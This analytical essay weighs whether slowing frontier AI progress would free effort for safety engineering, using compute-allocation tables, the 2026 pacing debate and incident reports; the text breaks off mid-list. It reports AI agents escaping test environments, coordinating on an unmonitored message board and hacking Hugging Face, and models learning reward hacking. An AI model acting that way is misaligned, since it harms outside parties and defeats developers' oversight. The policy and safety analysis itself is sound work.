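# Whether slowing AI capability progress improves safety engineering and incident prevention

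## What does it mean to say that slower progress would make AI work safer?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models make them able to do harder tasks and try to keep them from doing harm during training, testing and use. Many people in the field think capability has advanced faster than safety work, and some want to slow it down until safety work catches up. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined them in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also slow their gains in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

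*Capability progress* means the rate at which the most advanced models become able to do harder tasks. A *slowdown* is any reduction in that rate, whether a company chooses it or a government or a shortage of chips imposes it. A *pause* is a slowdown in which some kind of work stops completely. A company that stops training its largest model for two weeks while its other teams carry on has paused only that training. Amodei wants a slowdown, which he calls pacing. He writes that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm it, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and again asked the industry to slow down enough to get through safely.

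Amodei says he changed his mind for two reasons. First, AI systems have begun to do a substantial share of the work of building their successors, so each advance speeds up the next. Second, in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. This was an *incident*, meaning an event in which an AI system under development or in use did unauthorised or harmful things, or nearly did. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time well.

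Amodei would like the extra time to go to "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside AI models), and testing and evaluation, according to The Indian Express. Time probably does not help all of these equally. It helps testing mainly because an evaluator with six weeks can run more tests than one with two. The benefit to interpretability is less predictable. Researchers have worked on it for years, yet Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that developers understand a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models.

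### From the 2023 pause letter to the employees' letter

The proposal to slow AI progress predates the incidents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to go at least half a year without training any model stronger than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. The letter proposed that laboratories use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit, and that policymakers set up regulators. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to a pause for alignment research,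 but it is weaker against a pause for securing networks and limiting access, since engineers could have done much of that work without a dangerous model to study.

Three months before that letter, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). It lists a version of the same objection among the reasons people gave her for not slowing down. The objection is that safety work may go best just before someone builds the dangerous system, in which case the right plan is to get as close as possible, stop, and do the work there. Amodei's position in 2026 is close to this, except that he favors slowing down at that point rather than stopping.

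Amodei came to this position gradually. In an earlier essay he described the same gap, with AI as a whole further ahead than the effort to understand it, and concluded that interpretability had to move faster. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still considered it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially. Then, on 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing. It was the first leading laboratory to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

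*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by staff of the leading AI companies, followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, build up security and tighten oversight, and they request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. They do not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, although people often cite the statement as a call to slow down. It had 1,324 signatories when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it on his weblog in early August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints an early tally that puts the signatories at about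 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The share was 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on headcounts from LinkedIn.

The letter is good evidence that many people close to the work are worried about its pace, but not that a slower pace would fix anything, because the signatories disagree about that. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more harmful than helpful, and he preferred having a plan to panicking.

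It is also not always clear who the extra time is for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that developers might have to pace AI to allow time "for society to harden around these new capability levels" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). People outside the AI companies would use that time to repair their own defences. This could be worthwhile even if engineers inside the companies did nothing differently, so it is a separate argument from the claim about safety engineering.

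### Operational safety and alignment research

Two items on Amodei's list, operational safety and alignment research, are very different kinds of work, and the case for a slowdown is different for each. *Operational safety* is the engineering that keeps AI systems from causing harm while companies train, test and run them. It includes isolating test machines, limiting access, monitoring, testing, and responding to incidents. *Alignment research* is the study of how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

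OpenAI faced a task of the first kind after the July incident, when it had to make sure that the unreleased prototype that had taken part could do no more damage. The company said in its disclosure about the attack, which Nolan quotes, that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". An engineer can list the copies of a model, lock each one, withdraw permissions, and then test the result by trying to get in. The steps are known and the job has an end, and a team with more people or another two weeks can do it more thoroughly.

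An example of the second kind is a tool that interpretability researchers have wanted for years, which Amodei compares to a highly accurate MRI scanner for the inside of a model. With it, a developer might see that a model was working towards something other than its assigned goal. Nobody knows what steps would lead to such a tool, but an extra year would allow more attempts, and perhaps one of them would succeed.

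The discussion from here on is mainly about operational safety. The claim is easiest to test there, since other industries also have deadlines, halts and accidents, and a number of the recent AI failures of this kind look avoidable. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, models in training at OpenAI had access for months to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Finding the board required someone to look, but no new theory of machine minds.

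The two kinds of work do overlap. Anthropic had its own, less severe incidents, and Infobae quotes Amodei as blaming them partly on imperfect filtering of broken training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for the results it gets in test environments, and a broken environment can reward the wrong thing. Filtering out broken environments is ordinary quality control, but when it fails, the model may learn to cheat, which is an alignment problem with an operational cause.

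Companies also have a reason to blame misconfiguration rather than misalignment. One complaint against Anthropic that thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* concerns a letter to Congress, which the company later walked back, that attributed its models' attacks on outsiders to "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". More time for engineers would fix the problem if misconfiguration was the only cause, but otherwise the problem would return in another form even if the engineers did their part perfectly.

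Some critics think the second case is the real one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), thezvi gave the name "operational excellence theory of alignment" to the view that good engineering plus moderate caution can reduce AI risk to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but doubts that this will last. In comments on the July letter that thezvi reproduces, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, calls human security measures futile once AI systems are improving themselves in earnest. If Soares is right, better operational safety would still prevent incidents with present systems but would barely reduce the largest danger.

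### Three ways to slow down

"Slowing down AI" can mean several things, and they do not treat safety staff alike. Grace separates three senses, each with an example.

In the first case, AI progress slows in general, as it would if funding for AI declined. The same funding pays for security engineers and evaluators, and a decline would not direct more of it to them. A company short of cash may even cut their jobs early, because little revenue can be traced to their work.

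Her second sense is a shift of effort from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes to other work. Broad concern about very large models might, for example, move people and money to different projects. The slowdown is a side effect of that shift. This is roughly what thezvi wanted from the labs even before the July incident: more resources for alignment and safety, with no regret if raw capabilities came a bit later. The other work could be safety work, but it could just as well be a new shopping assistant. If it is safety work, safety teams gain by definition, so their gain is not evidence that slowing down frees anyone.

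The third sense is a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Researchers in that category have to pause that work, and some might be able to help with security or testing. The existing safety staff get busier and have more say, because the restart depends on their findings. Amodei's pacing resembles a mild version of this, in which work continues but each advance has to wait for its safeguards.

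The claim that a slowdown helps safety engineering is least plausible in Grace's first sense and has almost no content in the second. It needs the most support in the third, where a company's own choices during the halt also matter most.

### Where the effort would go

Advocates of slowing down usually assume that staff, computing power or management attention would move from capability work to safety work, a shift called *reallocation*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, one of the signatories whom thezvi quotes, expects new models every couple of weeks that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment, and fears that efforts to reduce the risks will not keep up. On this view, a slower schedule would give the people who are rushing to check the next model time to finish securing the previous one.

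The rival hypothesis is that a slowdown would reduce safety work along with everything else. Safety teams need advanced models to study, computing power to run their tests, and an employer that can pay for both. *The Checklist*, an older essay from inside Anthropic, says that without enough computing power, or after a botched training run, the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute to safety. The essay presents this as a reason for Anthropic to stay near the front, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it. The dependence may still be real, but it applies more clearly to alignment research than to securing a server.

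A third possibility, which gets less attention, is that safety effort does not respond to pace at all. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had kept an interpretability team going through fierce competition, although the work had no commercial value for about its first four years. If so, the founders' convictions kept that team in place, and a calmer market might not have made it any larger. Outside pressure could also determine safety effort regardless of pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technology develops in whatever direction makes money and that regulation shapes those incentives. If he is right, a company that slows down under unchanged incentives may put the time it frees up into products. Anthropic's firmest promise in September, to let outside evaluators work inside the company, also fits this possibility. As Infobae notes,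 Anthropic did not promise to slow down on its own.

A hypothetical example shows how much the three possibilities differ. If a company has 100 people in operational safety and reaches a new level of capability every six months, it does 600 person-months of safety work per step. Now suppose it slows down so that each step takes twelve months.

| Case | Safety staff | Person-months of safety work per capability step |
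|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 100 | 600 |
| The slowdown frees 50 people for safety | 150 | 1,800 |
| The slowdown halves all activity, safety included | 50 | 600 |
| Safety effort does not respond to pace | 100 | 1,200 |

The last row supports the advocates' case. Even though nobody has moved to safety, the company does twice as much safety work before each advance because the same people have twice as long. A slowdown can therefore help without any reallocation, as long as safety work shrinks by less than capability progress does. The third row is worse than it looks because, although safety work per step has held steady, half as many people now watch over existing models each month. All of these calculations assume that an extra month of work is equally useful whenever it happens, which is reasonable only if people's time is what is in short supply.

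## What must be true for a slowdown to free effort for safety?

Whether a slower company does more safety work per step of capability progress depends on what happens to its staff and computing power during the slowdown. The most careful arguments for slowing down are mainly about time and much less about staff and budgets.

### Why safety work needs time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses the term *capability restraint* for holding back AI development for safety. He argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers need to make enough of it at each stage to ensure that the next stage's models will not cause a catastrophe. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research themselves, because human researchers are "too scarce and slow", but he still thinks restraint matters because those systems also need time to work.

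*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) borrows a simple model from Carlsmith that makes the argument more exact. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it could build or deploy safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research raises the range and capability research raises the frontier. Development is safe while the range stays above the frontier. If evaluators find that the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold capability back until safety research catches up.

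The two philosophers use this model to argue against the view that a country should race to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Much safety research is evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden goals, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot stop. The ability to slow down therefore makes existing evaluations more valuable, even if nobody runs more of them. I would not extend this to all of operational safety, because an engineer who finds an open server can close it whether or not the company delays its next model.

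They also make a more general argument about what they call safety research dependence. Suppose racing makes AI development twice as fast throughout. Each generation of models then stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, researchers have therefore made less total progress on safety. If a company halves its speed instead, it should get twice as much safety work out of each generation.

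This partly answers the objection that alignment research would slow down too, because it needs advanced models both to study and to do some of the research. The argument depends on how much safety work is done at each level of capability, rather than each year. If the next model takes longer to arrive, researchers have more time to work with the current one.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the amount of safety work per month stays constant. Doubling the time doubles the work only if the same people keep working at the same rate with the same computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a slower developer to do more safety work per month, because fierce competition gives companies a reason to put most of their human and AI labor into capability. That is a reasonable guess, but a company that slows down because it has run out of money has different incentives.

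### The premises, and what would falsify them

The claim that a slowdown frees effort for safety has seven premises. *Compute* here means the chips and computing time that companies use to train, test and run models.

1. Capacity, meaning people's time and compute, is the binding constraint on safety work.
2. The people and compute that a slowdown frees can do that work.
3. Someone directs them to it, and not to products or the next training run.
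4. The total budget does not fall in step with capability work.
5. Extra safety work at today's level of capability still pays.
6. The added months of running present models do not cost more than they save.
7. Rivals do not use the gap.

The weaker claim, that the existing safety staff get more time for each step, requires every premise except the second and third.

A *binding constraint* on safety work is the input whose shortage limits how much gets done, so adding more of anything else changes little. A company could test whether capacity is that constraint by giving a safety team more people or compute and seeing whether it fixes more problems. OpenAI's models had a shared message board for months before the company noticed. If its engineers were too busy to look, a slower schedule might have helped them find it sooner. Extra staff would have made little difference if nobody had thought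 to look, or if the people who thought of it lacked the authority to act.

Compute is probably easier to move to safety work than people are. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that if its needs change, it may be left with leased infrastructure that suits them poorly. Compute also helps with only some safety work, such as running tests and the AI systems that monitor other AI systems. An engineer reviewing access permissions hardly needs it. A specialist in training methods might need months to learn network security, and experienced security staff would have to teach them. If newcomers became useful only in their third month, the second premise would be false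 for a two-week pause but could still be true for a year-long slowdown.

I expect most slowdowns to fail at the third premise. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, names two main uses for the compute that a slowdown frees. Companies can use it to earn revenue, most simply by running existing models for customers, or to do safety research. A company with investors to satisfy will be drawn to the revenue. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would count either use as a success, because it defines pacing as moving talent and compute out of the riskiest automated research and into either wider use of existing AI or research that makes further automation safer. A company could meet that definition without adding anyone to its safety teams. Amodei is stricter. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better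 AI?*, he thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen safeguards.

A government could require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety, as AI Futures Project proposes, but inspectors would struggle to check compliance because most research is likely to mix safety with capability. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of any work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then fund it alone but have to share the results with competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability.

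The work staff did during a slowdown is better evidence of whether it freed effort for safety than the company's announcements. For example, AI Futures Project warns that companies under a pause might generate training data for later use. Engineers who spend a pause that way are only doing the next training run's work early.

The budget premise fails if safety teams lose people or compute as fast as capability teams do, for example because a delayed model delays revenue. How much safety teams can afford to lose depends on how strongly the pace of research responds to compute, which the calculation below examines.

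The strongest evidence against the fifth premise would be that safety teams had finished every useful task on present models, or that their fixes stopped working with each new model. Amodei thinks the field is nowhere near finishing this work and describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. The premise seems to hold better for operational safety than for alignment research. Isolating a test machine also helps contain the next model, unless that model is good enough at hacking to get out. In alignment, the uncertainty is how much a year of extra work would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research. A year of work could still be useful, but it would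 leave much of the problem unsolved.

Waiting also adds risk, because a model that stays in service longer has more chances to do harm. The *state hazard* is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability, while the *step hazard* is the danger of each advance to a stronger one. On its own, a slowdown leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. Suppose the present model has a 0.5 percent chance per month of causing a serious accident, and a slowdown keeps it in use for six more months. That adds about 3 percentage points of risk. If the later models together carry a 20 percent risk, the extra safety work has to remove more than 3 points of it, or about a seventh, for the delay to reduce the total risk. A company can avoid much of the added risk by taking the model out of use, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the July incident.

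Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the whole world. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers at once, he calculates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whether one counts the lives of people alive now or the survival of civilisation. He thinks a reduction of that size is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

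The last premise concerns rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a company holds back, others can release a better model and win its customers, investors and best researchers. Those losses would also make the budget premise less likely to hold. Carlsmith notes that a leading company that slows down has only as much time as its lead gives it. A company that drops out of the race could put more of its resources into safety, but the companies still racing would go on creating the danger. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The premise would be false if a less careful rival reached the next level of capability on the date the slowed company would otherwise have reached it. The slowed company's own systems might be more secure, but everyone else would face the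 new models as soon as they would have without the slowdown.

### A worked example

Much depends on where the freed resources go, as some rough numbers illustrate. Gan describes a company assumed to put 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The safety figure is plausible: according to Gan, safety made up about 6 percent of research compute in Anthropic's accounts for one week of 2026.

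In this example, *safety input per capability step* is the compute allocated to safety each month multiplied by the number of months the step takes. The earlier example with 100 safety staff measured it in person-months.

Gan assumes that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the compute used for it, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. If the company halves the compute it uses for capability research, that research proceeds at about 0.71 times its previous speed, and a step that used to take six months takes about eight and a half.

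The square root is only one possible rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also allows pace to respond more weakly or strongly to compute, up to direct proportion, where halving compute doubles the length of each step. The table gives the results under the square-root and proportional rules, with the old safety input per step set at 1.

| After the company halves its capability compute | Safety compute, as a share of the company's original total | Safety input per step, square-root rule | Safety input per step, proportional rule |
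|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is halved too | 2.5% | 0.71 | 1 |
| Safety is untouched | 5% | 1.41 | 2 |
| A tenth of the freed compute goes to safety | 7.5% | 2.12 | 3 |
| All the freed compute goes to safety | 30% | 8.49 | 12 |

Under the square-root rule, a company that halves all its compute does less safety work per step than before, because each step takes only 41 percent longer while safety has half the compute. Under the proportional rule, each step takes twice as long, so the amount of safety work per step stays the same.

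If capability compute changes by a factor of *c* and safety compute by a factor of *k*, safety input per step changes by *k*/√*c* under the square-root rule and by *k*/*c* under the proportional rule. If the company halves its capability compute, it can therefore cut safety compute by up to 29 percent under the square-root rule, or 50 percent under the proportional rule, without reducing safety input per step. Cutting both by the same proportion cannot raise safety input per step under either rule.

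### What the example leaves out

The example holds the company's total compute fixed, although companies keep buying chips. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Halving the share of compute used for capability research adds 4.1 months to this period, but would add 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed company has more chips by the time it reaches the later steps.

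The whole period is then only 23 percent longer, instead of 41 percent. The effect on safety is less clear. If safety progress depends on time and on safety's *share* of compute, as Gan assumes, a safety team with an unchanged share makes 23 percent more progress. If it depends on the *amount* of compute, the team makes about 70 percent more, because the extra months come at the end, when the company has the most chips.

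The table also leaves out AI's own contribution to research. Gan assumes that by the end of the period, the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. With total compute fixed, halving capability research still makes every step 1.41 times as long, but this adds little time to the late steps because they are so short. A step of six months gains two and a half months, while a step of 18 days gains about a week. AI Futures Project criticizes fixed compute shares partly because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. The group would prefer to have it later, when the danger is greater and smarter models can help with safety work.

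Diminishing returns affect the figures most. The table counts six times the safety compute as six times the safety work, which is generous. Gan assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety compute, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent raises learning by only about a fifth. By this formula, sending all the freed compute to safety increases learning per step to 2.4 times its old level, far short of 8.5 times.

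The same assumption makes a uniform cut look better. If the formula also holds below 5 percent, a range Gan does not consider, learning per step rises to about 1.2 times its old level even when safety loses half its compute, because the part of learning that needs only time gains more than the rest loses. The table's poor result for uniform cuts therefore applies to safety work that needs dedicated resources, such as securing servers, which engineers cannot do just by waiting and watching.

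### Moving resources without slowing down

The table's largest result, 8.5, is the product of two changes. Safety gets six times as much compute, and each step takes 1.41 times as long. Most of the gain comes from the increase in safety compute, which a company could make without slowing down.

The company could take the compute from customers. Moving five percentage points from customers to safety doubles safety input per step and leaves capability research on schedule. Halving capability research and leaving safety unchanged would increase safety input per step by less. Gan calculates the effect of a larger transfer, which raises safety's share of compute from 5 to just under 15 percent and cuts customers' share from 45 to about 35 percent. Safety input per step almost triples, and every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services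 they would have received over the period, and a company short of revenue might find this harder than a delay.

The advantage depends on returns to safety work not falling too fast. Under Gan's learning formula, the larger transfer raises what the company learns per step by about 36 percent, slightly less than the 41 percent it would get from halving capability research and leaving safety effort unchanged. So time matters, particularly for research that advances by watching models and thinking about what they do. But much of operational safety is a backlog of known tasks, where the returns to extra staff should not fall much until the backlog runs out.

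The same pattern holds for a policy that combines a slowdown with a safety requirement. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. It assumes that the safety research would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute used for capability research. For a company that starts from Gan's split, the square-root rule implies that each step would take about 2.2 times as long and receive about 11 times as much safety input. If the government imposed the same slowdown but let the company give all the freed compute to customers, each step would receive only about 2.2 times as much safety input.

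Operational safety therefore depends more on where the freed resources go than on the slowdown itself. AI Futures Project recommends that companies and the government pilot a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, although its members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively yet. A company with unsecured test machines could also assign more engineers to securing them this month without delaying a model, if it were willing to take those engineers off a product.

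## What limits safety work inside AI companies?

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. All four companies could afford more security engineers. Whether a slower schedule would have helped depends on why they had not secured those environments.

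Several things besides capacity can limit safety work. It can lack *knowledge*, because for some problems nobody has a method that works. It can lack *priority*, when managers could supply the people and time but choose other work. It can also lack *model capability*, because some research needs stronger models, either to study or to do part of the work. A slowdown affects each of these limits differently.

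| What is short | Effect of a slowdown | What would help at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Existing staff get more time before each new model | Hiring, or more compute for safety |
| Knowledge | Researchers can make more attempts, which may all fail | New ideas, and more people to try them |
| Priority | Little, unless a deadline was the reason for the choice | A different decision by managers, or outside pressure |
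| Model capability | The stronger models arrive later, but researchers have longer with each one | Giving safety teams the best models first |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether capacity or priority limits a company's safety work. A security team may be too small today because managers chose to hire other people last year. The clearest sign of a priority problem is that managers refused a request the company could have met.

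### Testing time and unread data

OpenAI gave its testers six months to examine GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. An unnamed OpenAI representative told The Washington Post that the company had compressed the safety review of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week and was rethinking its approach, according to TechYes. A spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that by April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they were getting "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. These evaluations look for dangers such as a user tricking a model into explaining how to make a bioweapon.

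These figures probably overstate the loss of scrutiny, because testers can automate more than they could in 2023. But engineers still need time to fix any fault a test finds and to check that the fix works. A tester who has only a few days may find a fault too late for anyone to do either before the release.

Some outside evaluators now get more time to study models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups to assess its models during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training has given models a reason to work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. That is 24 person-months of review, but it is a pilot and does not lengthen the tests before each release.

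Figures on staff and compute are much scarcer. One of the few is Gan's figure of 6 percent of research compute at Anthropic, which does not by itself show whether safety teams had too little. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided in the autumn to move dozens of technical staff into safety work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. This suggests that its managers thought safety teams had too little.

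The best evidence of overloaded staff comes from a Reuters report on the attack on Hugging Face, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once. According to the summary in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, the tests move so fast and generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

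The dates fit that account. OpenAI's agents began trying to leave their test environment around 9 July and were breaking into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. *How did OpenAI miss its own agent going rogue?*, in The News International, reports that OpenAI staff confirmed the link from the company's own logs on the weekend of 18 July, only after Hugging Face had published a blog post about the attack. By then the evidence had been in the logs for about a week. OpenAI told Reuters that its report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when asked what they were.

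This is good support for a slowdown, since a company that runs fewer tests at once can watch each more closely. However, The Decoder also reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. OpenAI could have monitored that system without slowing down, although someone would still have had to read the alerts.

On 27 June, responders did investigate a monitoring tool's alert about suspicious activity, and they traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So some employees appear to have known about such a board two weeks before the attack, although thezvi wrote in August, before OpenAI's technical report came out, that the company detected it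 only after the attack. In that report, OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Having more people to read alerts would not have prevented this mistake, but more time per alert might have if the staff on call were rushed. The published accounts do not establish whether they were.

### What managers chose

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told The New York Times, which saw the messages, that the company added no security protocols.

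Employees asked for better monitoring, and managers refused, citing a release date. A later date would have removed that reason, so a slowdown might have helped even though this looks like a problem of management priorities. It would probably help more if rivals slowed down too.

A deadline explains less of another complaint in the same investigation, because OpenAI's engineers did not have to find the problems themselves. Independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, but a spokesperson said the company had acted immediately on flaws that outsiders reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads AI Futures Project, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training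 practices at OpenAI, though he thought other AI companies were not much better.

The best-known dispute over priorities is older and concerns alignment research. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never come close to getting its 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but Fortune heard much the same complaint from other people.

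The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not what it bought later. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's main scenario, a fifth of today's stock is only 1.25 percent of the stock two years from now. A safety team with a fixed allowance can therefore have a shrinking share of the company's compute even if the company keeps its promise.

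Competition pushes managers towards such choices but doesn't fully determine them. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors before its shares went on sale in November 2026 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Yet the post also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If the claim is accurate, managers can decide to wait even under this commercial pressure.

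### How long would alignment research need?

Better-funded teams would still face problems that nobody knows how to solve. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME, according to The Decoder, that the company always tries to patch the ways out of its test environments, but "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that developers across the industry have not solved their problems well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

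Experts disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so they conclude that a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement.

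Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk should go. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent and that each extra year of research halves it. Two years would cut it to 5 percent, but getting below 1 percent would take five. Both sides could accept those numbers. The conflict is sharper over Amodei's second essay, where he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland reads him as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to achieve this.

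The steady halving is only an illustration, and research that lacks a method rarely progresses so evenly. Several years might produce nothing, and then a single discovery might solve much of the problem, so it is hard to predict how much a given delay would help.

Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit would also gain less time than the year or two he has in mind. He wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland reports that his group projects a delay of about two months in the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months in the automation of nearly all white-collar work, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they fall far enough short of a year that alignment researchers should not plan on an extra year from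 this measure alone.

thezvi, who doubts that good operations will be enough for long, makes a different objection to Amodei's optimism. He says that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In thezvi's view, he has not explained why he thinks it can, or how he would find out that it could not. If this criticism is right, a company could use its extra time diligently, close every known hole, and still have no way of telling whether the next model was safe.

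Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi, listed what he would like to do if AI development were slower. He wants far better interpretability and a much better science of how AI behavior develops, both of which depend on discoveries. He also wants detailed investigations of individual incidents and plenty of practice for outside auditors, which depend mainly on people and time.

### AI systems as safety researchers

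Thomas would also put great effort into automating alignment research. If AI systems can do the work, a company could make up for a shortage of researchers without delaying anything. In August 2026, an Anthropic-led team tested this by building automated researchers from the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and having them train smaller, publicly available models to behave better (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

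They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- power seeking
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting the way a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty
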